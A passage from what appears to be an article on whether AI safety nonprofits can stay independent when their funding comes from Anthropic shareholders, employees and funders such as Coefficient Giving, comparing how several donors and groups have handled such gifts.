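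None of these methods would detect research that never began because no one funded it. Funders would have to let someone study their rejected applications to find out whether proposals that threatened Anthropic did worse than others of similar quality. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves. Opening Coefficient Giving's records to such a study would be a good way to apply the same principle to funders.

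### The four questions

The community has no agreed standard on money from people who own shares in a lab. Several groups think an evaluator shouldn't take money from the company it judges, and Anthropic has said much the same, although it pays Accenture to evaluate it. Nonprofits disagree about whether gifts from a lab's employees are acceptable, and few have said anything about money from early investors.

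Those who refuse such gifts treat their own rule as binding, as the Alignment Research Center did when it avoided Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz and Tuna also seem to have felt some obligation when they moved their stake to a nonprofit. But they said they did it because they didn't want to profit personally, and did not mention the independence of the groups they fund.

Dai's refusal has probably cost him a lot of money, since the same investment helped make Tallinn a billionaire. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any personal profit from a stake worth billions, though they were already giving away much of their fortune. Turning down a gift that would have paid for two more researchers may be harder for a small nonprofit than either of those decisions was.

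Safety research groups will probably depend more on Anthropic from next spring, when many of its employees can start donating their shares. A group that refuses these donations may have to rely more on Coefficient Giving, without knowing how much of Coefficient Giving's money will come from the same shares.
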